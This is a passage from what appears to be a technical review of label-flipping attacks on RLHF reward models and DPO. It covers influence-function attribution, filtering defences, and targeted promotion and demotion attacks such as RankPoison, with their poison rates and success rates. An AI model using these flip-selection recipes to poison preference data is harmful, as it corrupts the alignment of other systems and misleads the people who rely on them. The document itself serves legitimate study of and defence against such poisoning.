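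The kernel explains this difference. DPO scores a response by the probability of its particular tokens, and raising one token's probability can lower the probability of another token that would fit in the same place. Nobody corrupted any labels in this experiment, but an attacker could plant a rule like "prefer agreement", and the arithmetic would be the same. A poisoning result for a DPO model may therefore not hold for a reward model trained on the same comparisons, at least when the test responses use different words.

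The contrast was weaker on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The models with a scalar head were usually more accurate, though they too were less accurate than on the original responses. On mathematics and code, the DPO models did as well or better.

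### How long the kernel stays the same

Razin and colleagues trained the whole network in all these experiments, although their calculation assumes a frozen one. Full training adds terms to the kernel that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. The results still matched the predictions, so the researchers conclude that these terms do not cancel the effect they identified. The terms are also small at the start of training if the head's weights are, because those weights multiply every gradient that reaches the rest of the network.

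If the kernel stays constant during training, the linear calculation applies to the neural model with g in place of z. Theorists first proved that the kernel stays constant for extremely wide networks. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a constant kernel also describes the fine-tuning of pretrained language models. On 14 language tasks, it often did when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word, as in pretraining. A reward model has a new scalar head instead of word predictions, so the result may not apply to it.

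A developer can also keep the kernel nearly constant by penalising distance from the pretrained parameters, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows in theory and in experiments. The penalty also adds a λ term to H, which limits how far a flip can move the parameters in directions where there is little clean data.

Without such a penalty, a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning, but perhaps mostly in size. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that the kernel's overall size changes while its directions remain stable, so fine-tuning mostly strengthens features the model already had. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar finding by Ren and Sutherland, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same. If this is also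 true of reward models, the kernel at the start of training should be a better guide to which margins a flip affects than to how much they change.

The prediction is most doubtful when the model has to learn a new feature. Before training, a network may hardly distinguish prompts that contain an unusual trigger from prompts that don't. The kernel would then predict that a flip on a trigger prompt affects both kinds about equally. If training builds an interaction between the trigger and refusal, the flip's later effect will be stronger on trigger prompts and weaker elsewhere. The evidence for stable directions comes from ordinary fine-tuning data and does not settle this case. More generally, Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about training with a nearly constant kernel may not explain how networks learn features.

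The length of training matters even if the kernel is constant. In the example with two features, the first step after the flip lowers the margins of the pairs (1, 0) and (1, 2) equally, because they overlap equally with the flipped comparison. The weight on examples rises only later, which brings the margin of (1, 2) back to its original value. If the developer stops training early, that margin is still below its original value.

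Something similar happens when language models train directly on responses, though for a different reason. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes models of up to 2.8 billion parameters trained on preferred responses from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. Rephrased versions of a training response first became more probable and then less probable. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one response's probability lowers the others, and this effect eventually outweighs the boost a rephrasing gets from its similarity to the training response. Reward scores have no such constraint, so a reward model lacks this cause of reversal. The thesis also reports a direct effect across prompts. When the researchers paired a prompt with the preferred response to a different prompt, the probability of this mismatched response rose throughout training.

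Very long training can make the influence formula fail completely. If some set of weights orders every training comparison correctly and there is no penalty, the margins keep growing, H shrinks towards zero and the loss never reaches a minimum. Razin and colleagues show that a scalar head on a frozen network then settles into the direction that gives the largest possible margin to the comparisons that are hardest to separate. Deleting an easy comparison doesn't change this direction, but flipping it always does, because the old direction misorders the flipped comparison.

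### Many flips at once

For several flips, the formula sums the difference vectors and multiplies the result by H⁻¹. Components that the vectors share accumulate in the sum, while the rest partly cancel.

Randomly chosen flips have something in common too, because each one pushes against a correct or at least genuine preference. At the trained weights without a penalty, the contributions σ(−mᵢ)zᵢ add up to zero. For small margins σ(−m) is close to 1/2 − m/4, and substituting this gives Σzᵢ ≈ 2Hw. Flipping a random share p of the labels changes the gradient by about pΣzᵢ, so the weights change by

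$$-H^{-1}\,p\sum_i z_i\approx -2p\,w .$$

Randomly flipping a fraction p of the labels multiplies every margin by 1 − 2p and leaves the order of the responses unchanged. By this estimate, flipping a quarter of the labels halves the margins. In Wenbin Wu's experiments with neural reward models, halving them took flipping between a sixth and a third of the labels. The agreement may be partly luck, since the estimate assumes small margins and not all of his models' margins were small. But the calculation also explains why random flips mostly made the models less confident and had little effect on accuracy at low poison rates. Flips that all favour longer responses also increase the weight on length, which can change the order.

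The first-order formula becomes less reliable as more comparisons are flipped, because the factors σ(mⱼ)σ(−mⱼ) in H change along with the margins. For example, if response A beat B in 7 of 10 comparisons and no other comparisons link them, flipping four of the wins lowers the margin by 1.69, while the formula predicts 1.90. Flipping all seven leaves A with no wins, so the margin has no finite value, but the formula predicts a drop of only 3.33. In a neural model the gradients g also change, which can add a second source of error, and measuring the total error requires retraining on the poisoned data.

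## Tracing held-out reward errors to training comparisons

Data attribution reverses the last section's calculation. A researcher starts with held-out pairs that a trained reward model orders wrongly and looks for the training comparisons that lowered their margins. Any training comparison could be responsible, because a neural reward model shares its parameters across prompts.

Retraining the model without each comparison in turn would directly measure that comparison's effect on a held-out error, but it would take 15,000 training runs for the dataset that Min and colleagues used. Influence functions estimate these effects from one trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, from a previous maximum of 300 million.

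### Estimating influence in a large reward model

The estimate begins with gradients. For a held-out pair t with margin mₜ, the gradient of the loss is −σ(−mₜ)gₜ, where gₜ is the difference between the two responses' score gradients. The factor σ(−mₜ) is largest for pairs the model gets wrong, so mistakes dominate. Training comparisons have gradients of the same form. Min and colleagues add up the gradients of all the held-out pairs, which makes the influence of training comparison i on the total held-out loss

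$$-\sum_t \sigma(-m_t)\,\sigma(-m_i)\;g_t^{\top}H^{-1}g_i .$$

A positive value means that giving the comparison more weight would raise the loss, so the comparison harms the model on this held-out set.

The difficult part is H⁻¹. Min and colleagues use an approximation called DataInf, which suits models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, small add-ons like the one they trained. DataInf replaces H with the average of vvᵀ over the training comparisons, where v is the gradient of a comparison's loss, and adds λI. Inverting that average is still too expensive, but each comparison's own matrix has a simple inverse:

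$$(\lambda I+vv^{\top})^{-1}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lambda+v^{\top}v}\right).$$

DataInf averages these inverses instead of inverting the average. Multiplying a gradient by the result takes only dot products between gradients.

DataInf's shortcut introduces error. Suppose every gradient has size 1, λ is 0.1, and of every 100 comparisons, 90 have gradients only on the weight for length, nine only on the weight for refusals and one only on the weight for a trigger. The exact inverse multiplies gradients on these three weights by 1.0, 5.3 and 9.1, while DataInf multiplies them by 1.8, 9.2 and 9.9. DataInf therefore treats the trigger and refusals almost the same, although nine times as many comparisons constrain the weight for refusals. It would therefore tend to understate the relative influence of a comparison that exploits a very rare feature. Min and colleagues note that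 the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, and that the actual error is unknown for a model of this size because nobody can compute the exact answer.

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) use the conjugate gradient method instead. For each held-out pair, they look for the vector x that solves (H + λI)x = ∇ℓₜ, where ∇ℓₜ is the gradient of that pair's loss. They start from zero, check how far the left side is from the right, take a step that reduces the gap, and repeat. Each step needs the product of H with one vector, which software can compute by differentiating twice, without writing out H. The dot product of x with each training comparison's gradient then gives that comparison's influence, up to sign. They have to solve a new system for every held-out pair, and they used 100 pairs and a model with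 only 1.2 million trainable parameters.

Storage is the other obstacle. One gradient in Min and colleagues' model takes up 160 megabytes, so 100,000 comparisons would need 15.6 terabytes. To compress a gradient, they shuffle its 42 million entries, multiply each by +1 or −1 at random, divide the list into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries and keep only the sum of each bin. They use the same shuffle and signs for every gradient, so in a dot product between two compressed gradients, the products of matching entries remain and those of unrelated entries tend to cancel. Each gradient shrinks to 256 kilobytes and the whole collection to 24 gigabytes. In the sycophancy experiment, scores from compressed gradients correlated at 0.93 with scores from full ones. Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11 hours, but scoring them afterwards took 92 seconds.

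### How well influence scores find flipped labels

To create the length bias, Min and colleagues took a fifth of the training comparisons and reversed the label wherever the shorter response was preferred. For sycophancy, they had two language models rate every response from 1 to 5, and reversed some labels where the preferred response was slightly less sycophantic than the other. They then scored each training comparison by its influence on a held-out set chosen to expose the bias. The length set had 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was shorter, and the sycophancy set had 171 pairs in which it was less sycophantic.

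The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen flipped comparison higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Length flips | Sycophancy flips |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the held-out loss | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low predicted probability for the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from held-out activations | 0.576 | 0.560 |
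| Distance to nearest held-out neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence scores also detected flipped pairs better than two language models that judged the pairs directly. At the same false-alarm rate, the scores detected 5.3 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o did and 25.6 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the sycophancy flips, the gaps were 14.8 and 11.9 points, respectively. Both language models date from 2024, so a current one might do better.

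An AUC of 0.8 still leaves many false positives to sort out. A detector that catches 80% of the length flips also flags 34% of the unflipped comparisons, so only about one in seven flagged comparisons is a flip. For sycophancy, only about one in sixteen is a flip.

Some of the false alarms are still worth checking, because the original dataset also contains bad labels. Min and colleagues trained a model on the original labels and took the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence on the short-answer pairs. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the study, then judged the responses again without seeing the labels. They disagreed with 47 of the labels, compared with 13 in the random sample of 100. With the sycophancy pairs as the held-out set, they disagreed with 55 labels in the flagged sample and 33 in a random one.

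### From a held-out loss to a map of spread

These results are good evidence that a label affects conversations other than its own. Apart from the factor σ(−mᵢ), which depends only on the training comparison, a comparison's influence score consists of products between its gradient and the gradients of held-out pairs. If prompts shared no parameters, all these products would be zero and the detector could do no better than chance. The second row of the table ranks comparisons by how low a probability the model gives their label, which is equivalent to ranking them by σ(−mᵢ) alone, and has an AUC of 0.616 for length. The overlap between training and held-out gradients raises this to 0.800.

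However, the scores measure disagreement with the held-out set, which isn't the same as error. When Min and colleagues switched to held-out pairs in which the longer response was preferred, the AUC fell to 0.202, which means the detector ranked most flipped comparisons as helpful. The linear calculation predicts this, because a flip towards length lowers the loss on such pairs. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises influence scores for DPO because they are computed as if the validation set were an infallible guide to how the model should generalise.

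The surfing comparison's very harmful score is a sum over the held-out set, so it shows that the comparison lowered the margins of short, good answers on balance, but not which margins it lowered. A comparison that raised half of the held-out margins and lowered the other half could score close to zero, however far its effects reached. Length flips avoid this cancellation because they all push in one direction and the held-out pairs all differ in that direction too, so their spread is about the easiest kind to detect.

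In a second experiment, Min and colleagues simulated a careless labeller, Bob, who weighs four features (correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) differently from an expert, Alice. They trained a reward model on Bob's 8,218 comparisons, scored each comparison by its influence on the loss over Alice's 432, and looked for the feature weights that best separated the more harmful half from the less harmful half. Bob initially agreed with Alice on 73% of labels. Adopting the new weights raised his agreement by 15.8%, though the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Bob's errors affected the held-out loss clearly enough to show in which direction he was wrong. But Bob makes the same kind of mistake on every prompt, so this experiment does not test narrower errors either.

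Tracing works much less well when the held-out pairs come from a different dataset. Min and colleagues kept the HH-RLHF training data but used 145 short-answer pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts come from real ChatGPT users and whose responses come from a newer model. The AUC for length flips fell to 0.620, hardly better than the 0.616 from predicted probabilities alone. The size of the set is unlikely to explain the drop, since 50 pairs from HH-RLHF were enough for nearly full performance. Perhaps the flips had less effect on such different text, or perhaps the approximations were less accurate there. Retraining would show which explanation is right, but Min and colleagues did not retrain for this comparison.

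Nobody seems to have published the separate influence of every training comparison on every held-out pair for a reward model. Calculating this for the length experiment would take little compute, about 39 million dot products between compressed gradients. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did compute a separate score for each of their 100 held-out pairs, but averaged the scores before using them. Their model also never saw the prompts, so even the unaveraged scores could not have shown how influence passes from one prompt to another.

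### Retraining on corrected data

An influence score is a prediction, and the obvious test is to change the data and train again. Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the comparisons with the most harmful scores and retrained the reward model:

| Training labels | Accuracy, shorter response preferred | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
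| Top 3.28% reversed | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| Top 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| Top 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original, before poisoning | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

The researchers reversed as many labels as they had flipped and got a model much like the original, although the detector isn't accurate enough for most of the reversed labels to have been the flipped ones. This makes sense if the flips did their damage through a shared weight on length, because any set of reversals that pushes that weight back would undo the damage.

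Reversing more labels raised accuracy on the short-answer pairs above its original level. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra reversals removed biased labels that had been in the dataset from the start. That may be part of the explanation, but accuracy on the other pairs fell well below its original level and the weighted average barely changed, which looks more like the model acquiring a bias towards short answers. The researchers also measured the gain on the same pairs they had used to choose which labels to reverse, so it is probably somewhat overstated.

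Fein and Aranguiz-Dias kept their test data separate. They used TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of online posts, and dropped the posts to save computing time, leaving about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. They trained a reward model on top of Llama-3.2-1B, removed the comparisons with the most harmful average influence, and trained again. Removing 10% gave the best result, raising accuracy by 1.5%. With 1,000 test pairs, sampling error can account for about three percentage points either way, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

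Removing helpful comparisons had a much larger effect. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ranked comparisons by gradient similarity, which uses the formula without H⁻¹. When they removed the 30% ranked most helpful, the retrained model's accuracy fell to chance. Removing the 30% that influence functions rated most helpful lowered accuracy to about 56%. Gradient similarity was therefore better at finding helpful comparisons, though it was no better than random removal at finding harmful ones. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that harmful comparisons go against a consensus in the training data and that only H reflects how strong the consensus is. The drop to chance means that accuracy on unseen summaries depended heavily on which other summaries people had compared.

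### Attribution across the stages of RLHF

A comparison can affect more than the reward model. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four language models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses (supervised fine-tuning), then continued with either PPO or DPO. Averaged over the models and both methods, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and truthfulness fell by 25%. Most of each change happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward model was used. A flipped label can therefore also do harm during supervised fine-tuning, by training the language model to imitate the worse response.

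To find the comparisons responsible, Li and colleagues applied DataInf with a different loss for each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO train the language model directly, so they could use the training losses. DataInf's formula doesn't apply to PPO, because the language model generates its own training text as it goes, so they attributed the reward model's preferences instead. For each test prompt, they paired the language model's responses from before and after PPO as a new comparison, with the later response preferred, and estimated which training comparisons led the reward model to prefer the later response.

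The top-scoring examples look plausible. In one comparison, the preferred response to a question about blonde people calls some stereotypes well-founded. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could remove such comparisons, but they did not test this by retraining without them. They also defend the method by saying that all the losses are convex. The formula requires the loss to be convex in the neural network's parameters, but the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the margin, not in those parameters.

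Tracing is also harder because a change to the reward model changes what the language model writes next, and so which responses the reward model scores. *RL-IF* (2026) accounts for this feedback and compares its estimates with 256 retraining runs on FrozenLake, a toy game in which an agent crosses a small grid. Its estimates correlated at 0.69 with the actual effect of removing a piece of training data. TracIn, a method based on gradient similarity, reached 0.54, with a much larger margin of error. Nothing comparable exists for a language model trained with PPO.

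*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence about the reward-model stage. It compares two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, the second trained on the same data as the first plus 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF. The first model ordered 57% of the HH-RLHF comparisons correctly and the second 74%, but 8% of the comparisons went from right to wrong. Training on each of those comparisons pushed its own margin up, so if the added data caused the reversals, other comparisons must have pushed the margins down harder.

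Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as an independent judge. It agreed with the human label on 47% of these reversed comparisons and on 86% of those that both models got right, so many of the human labels on the reversed comparisons were doubtful. Some of the 8% may also reflect only differences between two training runs, and Revel and colleagues did not trace any reversal to particular comparisons.

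### How far influence estimates agree with retraining

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theoretical objections and points out that developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches a minimum of its loss, where the formula is supposed to apply. Adding λI makes H invertible even where the loss is flat, but the formula then estimates the effect of retraining without the example under a penalty on moving away from the current parameters, rather than the effect of simply retraining without it. That may be a reasonable description of a short fine-tuning run, but it's an assumption.

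Influence functions have had mixed results on language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) finds that they performed poorly and erratically during fine-tuning, while comparing the hidden representations of two texts worked well throughout. The performance of versions with and without H rose and fell together, which points to the gradients as the cause. In a reward model, the problem should be worst for comparisons the model has learned to predict confidently, because σ(−mᵢ) is then close to zero. A poisoned comparison that has fully succeeded in changing the model can therefore appear to have had little influence.

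Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained GPT-2-type models on a text collection, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Where the second model failed and the first succeeded, the missing sentences must have mattered. They then looked at the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest for each test item:

- For quantifiers after "there is" or "there are", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern.
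- For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best figure with the largest model was 30%, although a plain keyword search found them every time.
- For facts, at most 35% mentioned both of the things that the fact connects.

Many of the other sentences were more loosely relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model with "the boy hurt himself". An influential comparison in a preference dataset may likewise share only part of a pattern with the error under investigation, so someone reading the top of the list could dismiss it as a false alarm. The paper also found that, for some patterns, the method worked only when the researchers subtracted a sentence's influence on an incorrect version of the test item from its influence on the correct one. This is more encouraging for reward models, because a margin already contains a subtraction of this kind.

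Because training is random, two runs on identical data give slightly different models, and the effect of removing one example can be smaller than that difference. *LoRIF* (2026) addresses this with repeated runs. It describes 50 removals of single examples from the training data of GPT-2 small, each repeated with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. The methods that best predicted the average effect of single removals also best predicted the effect of removing groups. No one appears to have run this test on a reward model. The retraining experiments by Min and colleagues and by Fein and Aranguiz-Dias all changed hundreds of comparisons at once, so they provide little evidence about whether the score of any single comparison is right.

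Adding up the influences of individual comparisons does not reliably give the influence of the group. Suppose an attacker injects ten identical comparisons that all push on a weight no other comparison affects, and the penalty λ is 0.1. Training raises the margin to 3.36. Removing one of the ten lowers it by 0.08, as the influence formula predicts. Adding up ten such estimates predicts a drop of 0.79 for removing them all, but the real drop is 3.36, about four times as large, because the penalty then returns the weight to zero. Each copy's estimated influence is small because the other nine still push the weight in the same direction.

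*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes a corrected estimate of the effect of removing a group of training examples. The estimate for a group is still the sum of its members' scores, so a researcher can find the most influential group of a given size by taking the comparisons with the highest scores. Such corrections matter more for poisoning than for ordinary mistakes, because attackers have reason to plant many similar comparisons, while honest annotators rarely repeat the same odd error.

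### Filtering as a defence

To filter out poisoned comparisons, a developer needs held-out pairs on which the poisoned model does badly. Min and colleagues could choose theirs because they knew the bias they had planted, but the victim of a targeted attack usually doesn't know the target. When Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned HH-RLHF, clean accuracy stayed at 71.8%, so an ordinary held-out set would have contained almost no errors caused by the poison for influence functions to trace.

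Low poison rates make filtering even harder. Wu and colleagues found a rate of 0.3% sufficient, which is 45 flips in a dataset of 15,000 comparisons. If influence scores worked as well as they did for length, catching 36 of those flips would mean also flagging about 5,000 honest comparisons.

Knowing the target helps find poisoned data, but not enough to remove all of it. *f-INE* (2025) reports a test on instructions poisoned to make a language model more negative about Joe Biden or abortion. These instructions train the model directly, without comparisons. For Biden, the method's top-ranked 20% of the training data contained just over 60% of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for an older gradient-based method called LESS. Deleting that fifth of the data would still have left more than a third of the poisoned instructions in place.

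Filtering has worked on at least one real dataset. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open language model trained with DPO on 378,341 comparisons. They found that it sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, but refused the same requests without one. Before DPO, the model refused both versions. No one had planted this behaviour. GPT-4o had graded the responses in the training data, and in some comparisons the response it rated highest complied with a harmful request while the other refused.

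Their method uses activations, the network's internal representations, instead of gradients. For each training comparison, they subtract the average activation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one, which gives a difference vector, as in the linear model. For each test prompt, they subtract the activation of the old model's response from that of the new model's response. The cosine similarity between the two vectors indicates whether the comparison pushed the model towards its new behaviour. This resembles the influence formula without H⁻¹, except that cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

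Xiao and Aranguri also arranged these similarities in a table, with test prompts as rows and training comparisons as columns, to give an approximate map of which comparisons affect which prompts. Clustering the rows and columns linked a group of harmful prompts with detailed instructions to a group of training comparisons that preferred compliance to refusal. Comparisons that correctly preferred refusal had negative similarities with the same prompts. Other clusters involved bold headings and longer replies to greetings. The researchers did not have to specify what they were looking for in advance, which partly solves the problem of the unknown target. However, the test prompts still have to bring out the behaviour, and a random sample of user prompts is unlikely to contain an attacker's secret trigger.

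They then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked comparisons, about 8% of the data, and repeated the DPO training. The rate of harmful responses on 120 test prompts fell by 63%, to 2.9%. Reversing the labels of those comparisons instead of removing them reduced the rate by 78%, to 1.7%. Rankings from LESS and from a language-model judge led to smaller improvements and took at least ten times as much computation.

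*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same method failed to reduce a model's tendency to agree with users, even with 60,000 comparisons removed, twice as many as Xiao and Aranguri removed. The paper's explanation is that sycophancy came from small contributions spread across the dataset, so no removable group was responsible. The ranking may also have missed the comparisons that mattered, and the failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right. If the paper is right, filtering will work best against behaviour that a distinct group of comparisons supports, such as compliance with harmful requests, and worst against a preference that thousands of ordinary comparisons each strengthen slightly.

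## Label-flipping experiments on responses that resemble the target

Wu and colleagues chose a target response, flipped labels to change its score, trained a reward model on the altered data and measured how far the score moved. Data attribution works in the opposite direction, from errors back to labels. Their work is the most direct early test of targeted label flipping. In the language-model experiment, however, the flipped comparisons very likely included some that contained the target, so the result mixes spread with direct corruption, the change in a response's score caused by comparisons that contain it.

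### Promoting and demoting a target

The paper covers robot control, video games and product reviews as well as language models, so it speaks of "outcomes". An outcome can be a response to a prompt, a short stretch of a robot's movement or a customer's review. To promote a target outcome c, the attacker flips labels to maximise

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[r(c)\ge r(x)\big],$$

the chance that the target scores at least as high as an outcome x drawn from the source P. Demotion minimises the same probability. The attacker can flip only a limited number of labels and does not know which opponents the target will later face, so outcomes already in the training data stand in for them.

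Wu and colleagues tried to promote the outcome that a clean reward model scored lowest in the dataset and to demote the one it scored highest. They regard these as the hardest targets. A promoted target starts with a success rate near zero, so a rate of 50% means it has moved from the bottom of the ranking to the middle.

The experiments compared two ways of choosing which labels to flip. The gradient-based method treats each label as a number that can vary continuously and estimates how much a small change in it would increase the target's lead over the average score. This is the same influence calculation as before, including H⁻¹, with that lead in place of a held-out margin. The attacker doesn't know the random starting point of the developer's network, so the method averages its estimates over several random starting points.

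To promote a target response, the other method flips the comparisons whose rejected response is closest to the target. To demote it, the method flips those whose preferred response is closest. Wu and colleagues measured closeness by the raw features, by the clean reward model's internal representation and by the clean scores. If a reward model scores similar responses similarly, then labeling a near copy of the target as the winner should raise the target's score too. But the method ignores the other response in each comparison and has no counterpart to H, so it can't predict cancellations like the one in the case involving length and examples.

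### Results on language models and control tasks

The language-model experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 30,000 entries labeled to show which response is less harmful. The reward model, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, was too large for the gradient-based method, so Wu and colleagues chose which labels to flip only by how close the responses were to the target. At a poison rate of 0.3%, or about 90 flips, the best attack succeeded 100% of the time at both promotion and demotion, with little loss of clean accuracy. Ranking by internal representation and ranking by clean score worked about equally well.

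Wu and colleagues then trained a language model with reinforcement learning on the poisoned reward model's scores. This time they promoted a randomly chosen response, which the language model picked less than 1% of the time without an attack. It picked that response 93% of the time at a 1% poison rate, 93.5% at 3% and 99% at 5%. The attack still worked after reinforcement learning, but comparing these figures with the earlier 100% gives little indication of how much reinforcement learning weakens it, because both the target and the measure had changed. They ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost, so the difference between 93% and 93.5% is not meaningful.

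For the other tasks they ran five trials with newly collected data. Success varied a lot:

| Task | Best promotion results |
|---|---|
| Product reviews (Amazon), neural network | 60–70% at a 1% poison rate, 100% at 5% |
| Simulated robot: Hopper | Over 60% at 5%, about 90% at 10% |
| Simulated robots: Reacher and Walker | Just over 50% at 10% |
| Atari video games | Nearly 50% at 5% |

Demotion was somewhat easier on the simulated robots. For Hopper, it succeeded almost every time at 1%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly in most of these tests.

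Neither method was best in every experiment. The gradient-based method did better on the robots, where the inputs are small, particularly at higher poison rates. On the reviews, ranking by closeness was much better against a neural network, though not against a linear model. Ranking by closeness also takes little compute, while one approximation of the gradient-based method took about 12 hours per attack on Atari.

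The attacker did not need to know the developer's exact network. On the robots, Wu and colleagues chose flips using a network with 16 units in its middle layer and tested them on one with 32. These flips worked almost as well as flips chosen using the 32-unit network. Success also fell only slowly as the attacker saw less of the data. Both results suggest that the connections between comparisons depend more on the data than on details of the network, at least for networks this small.

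### Direct corruption or spread?

In the language-model experiment, the target was itself in the training data. It had the lowest clean score of any outcome, so it had probably lost its own comparisons. Its distance from itself is zero, so those comparisons would be flipped first. Many other comparisons may have contained exact copies of the target, and an attacker who flips their labels corrupts the target directly. Wu and colleagues attribute the high success rate partly to the dataset's limited set of prompts and responses, which makes many outcomes identical.

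Even a per-item estimator, in which no effect can pass between prompts, can reach 100% on this measure. Suppose identical outcomes share one score, the target has lost to ten different responses to its prompt, and every other prompt has a single comparison. With a penalty λ of 0.1, the target scores −3.12, the lowest in the dataset, and the winning responses to other prompts score 1.06. Flipping the target's ten comparisons raises its score to 3.12, the highest in the dataset. Ten flips in a dataset of 30,000 comparisons are a poison rate of 0.03%, roughly a tenth of the rate in the experiment.

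The example also shows a weakness in the measure. The definition of success allows the target to be compared with responses to other prompts, but only margins between responses to the same prompt matter to a developer. The reinforcement-learning test is more relevant because the language model chose a response to a given prompt, but this test does not rule out direct corruption either.

The robot experiments are better evidence of spread. Each dataset had 1,250 comparisons between stretches of movement generated by random actions. Two stretches will almost never be identical, so few of the comparisons can have contained the target. For Hopper, raising the poison rate from 5% to 10% added about 62 flips, and success rose from over 60% to about 90%. If each stretch had its own separate score, flips that did not involve the target could not have helped it in this way, so the extra success must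 have come mostly from shared parameters. But all the movements came from one robot in one environment, which makes them much more alike than conversations about different subjects.

To separate the two effects for a language model, a researcher could train reward models on four versions of the same data:

| Labels flipped | What the change in the target's margin would measure |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point |
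| Comparisons containing the target or an exact copy | Direct corruption |
| The same number of comparisons on other prompts, with rejected responses close to the target | Spread |
| The same number of random comparisons on other prompts | The general effect of wrong labels |

The margin should be measured between the target and other responses to its own prompt, which the third and fourth versions would leave untouched. Repeating the third version with flips increasingly far from the target would show how quickly the spread weakens with distance. Wu and colleagues report no such control. Their language-model result shows that a chosen response is easy to promote when the attacker can flip comparisons that contain it, but it doesn't show how much the flips on merely similar responses contributed.

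### What the generalization theorem covers

Wu and colleagues also present a theorem on how well the attacks work outside the training sample. It addresses the problem that the attacker has to plan against stand-ins for the target's real opponents. Let N be the number of stand-ins and d the dimension of the space of reward functions, which for a linear model is the number of features. The theorem requires

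$$N>\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2(d+1)\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{4}{\gamma}\right).$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, the best success rate against the sample is at most ε below the best possible rate against new opponents from the same source. The learning theory used in the proof is meant to support a more useful conclusion, that an attack chosen on the sample will work nearly as well on new opponents.

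The theorem covers a fixed target response, chosen by the attacker, against opponents the attacker has never seen. It does not cover responses the attacker did not choose, including responses to other prompts. The proof doesn't use the training loss, and training matters only because it determines which reward functions the attacker's flips can produce. The theorem would hold even if flips had no effect on any score, because the best achievable success rate would be about equally low against the sample and against new opponents.

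The bound is also very loose. For d = 1,000, an error ε of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, it requires about 61 million samples, while 30,000 comparisons contain at most 60,000 outcomes. Even an error of 1, which guarantees nothing because success rates lie between 0 and 1, would require about 319,000. The proof also assumes that the sum of any two reward functions in the family is in the family, which is true of linear models but generally not of neural networks of a fixed size. The experiments therefore provide much better evidence than the theorem does that targeted flips work on neural reward models.

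### RankPoison and longer answers

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem of duplicate targets by attacking a general tendency. It shares several authors with the study of promotion and demotion. Its method, RankPoison, flips comparisons in which the shorter response won, so that the longer one is preferred. It avoids pairs to which a clean reward model gives very different safety scores, and favours those that differ most in length. Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, trained a LLaMA-7B reward model and used it to train a language model with PPO. As a baseline, they also flipped 5% at random from among the comparisons in which the shorter response had won.

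| Test | Clean labels | Random flips towards length | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer response higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model scores the safer response higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Average length of the language model's answers, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answer is longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Answer is harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

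The language model wrote its own answers to test prompts, so direct corruption can't easily explain why they became longer. When asked how to hotwire a car, the clean model refused in 88 tokens and the poisoned one in 136, mostly by repeating that hotwiring is dangerous and illegal.

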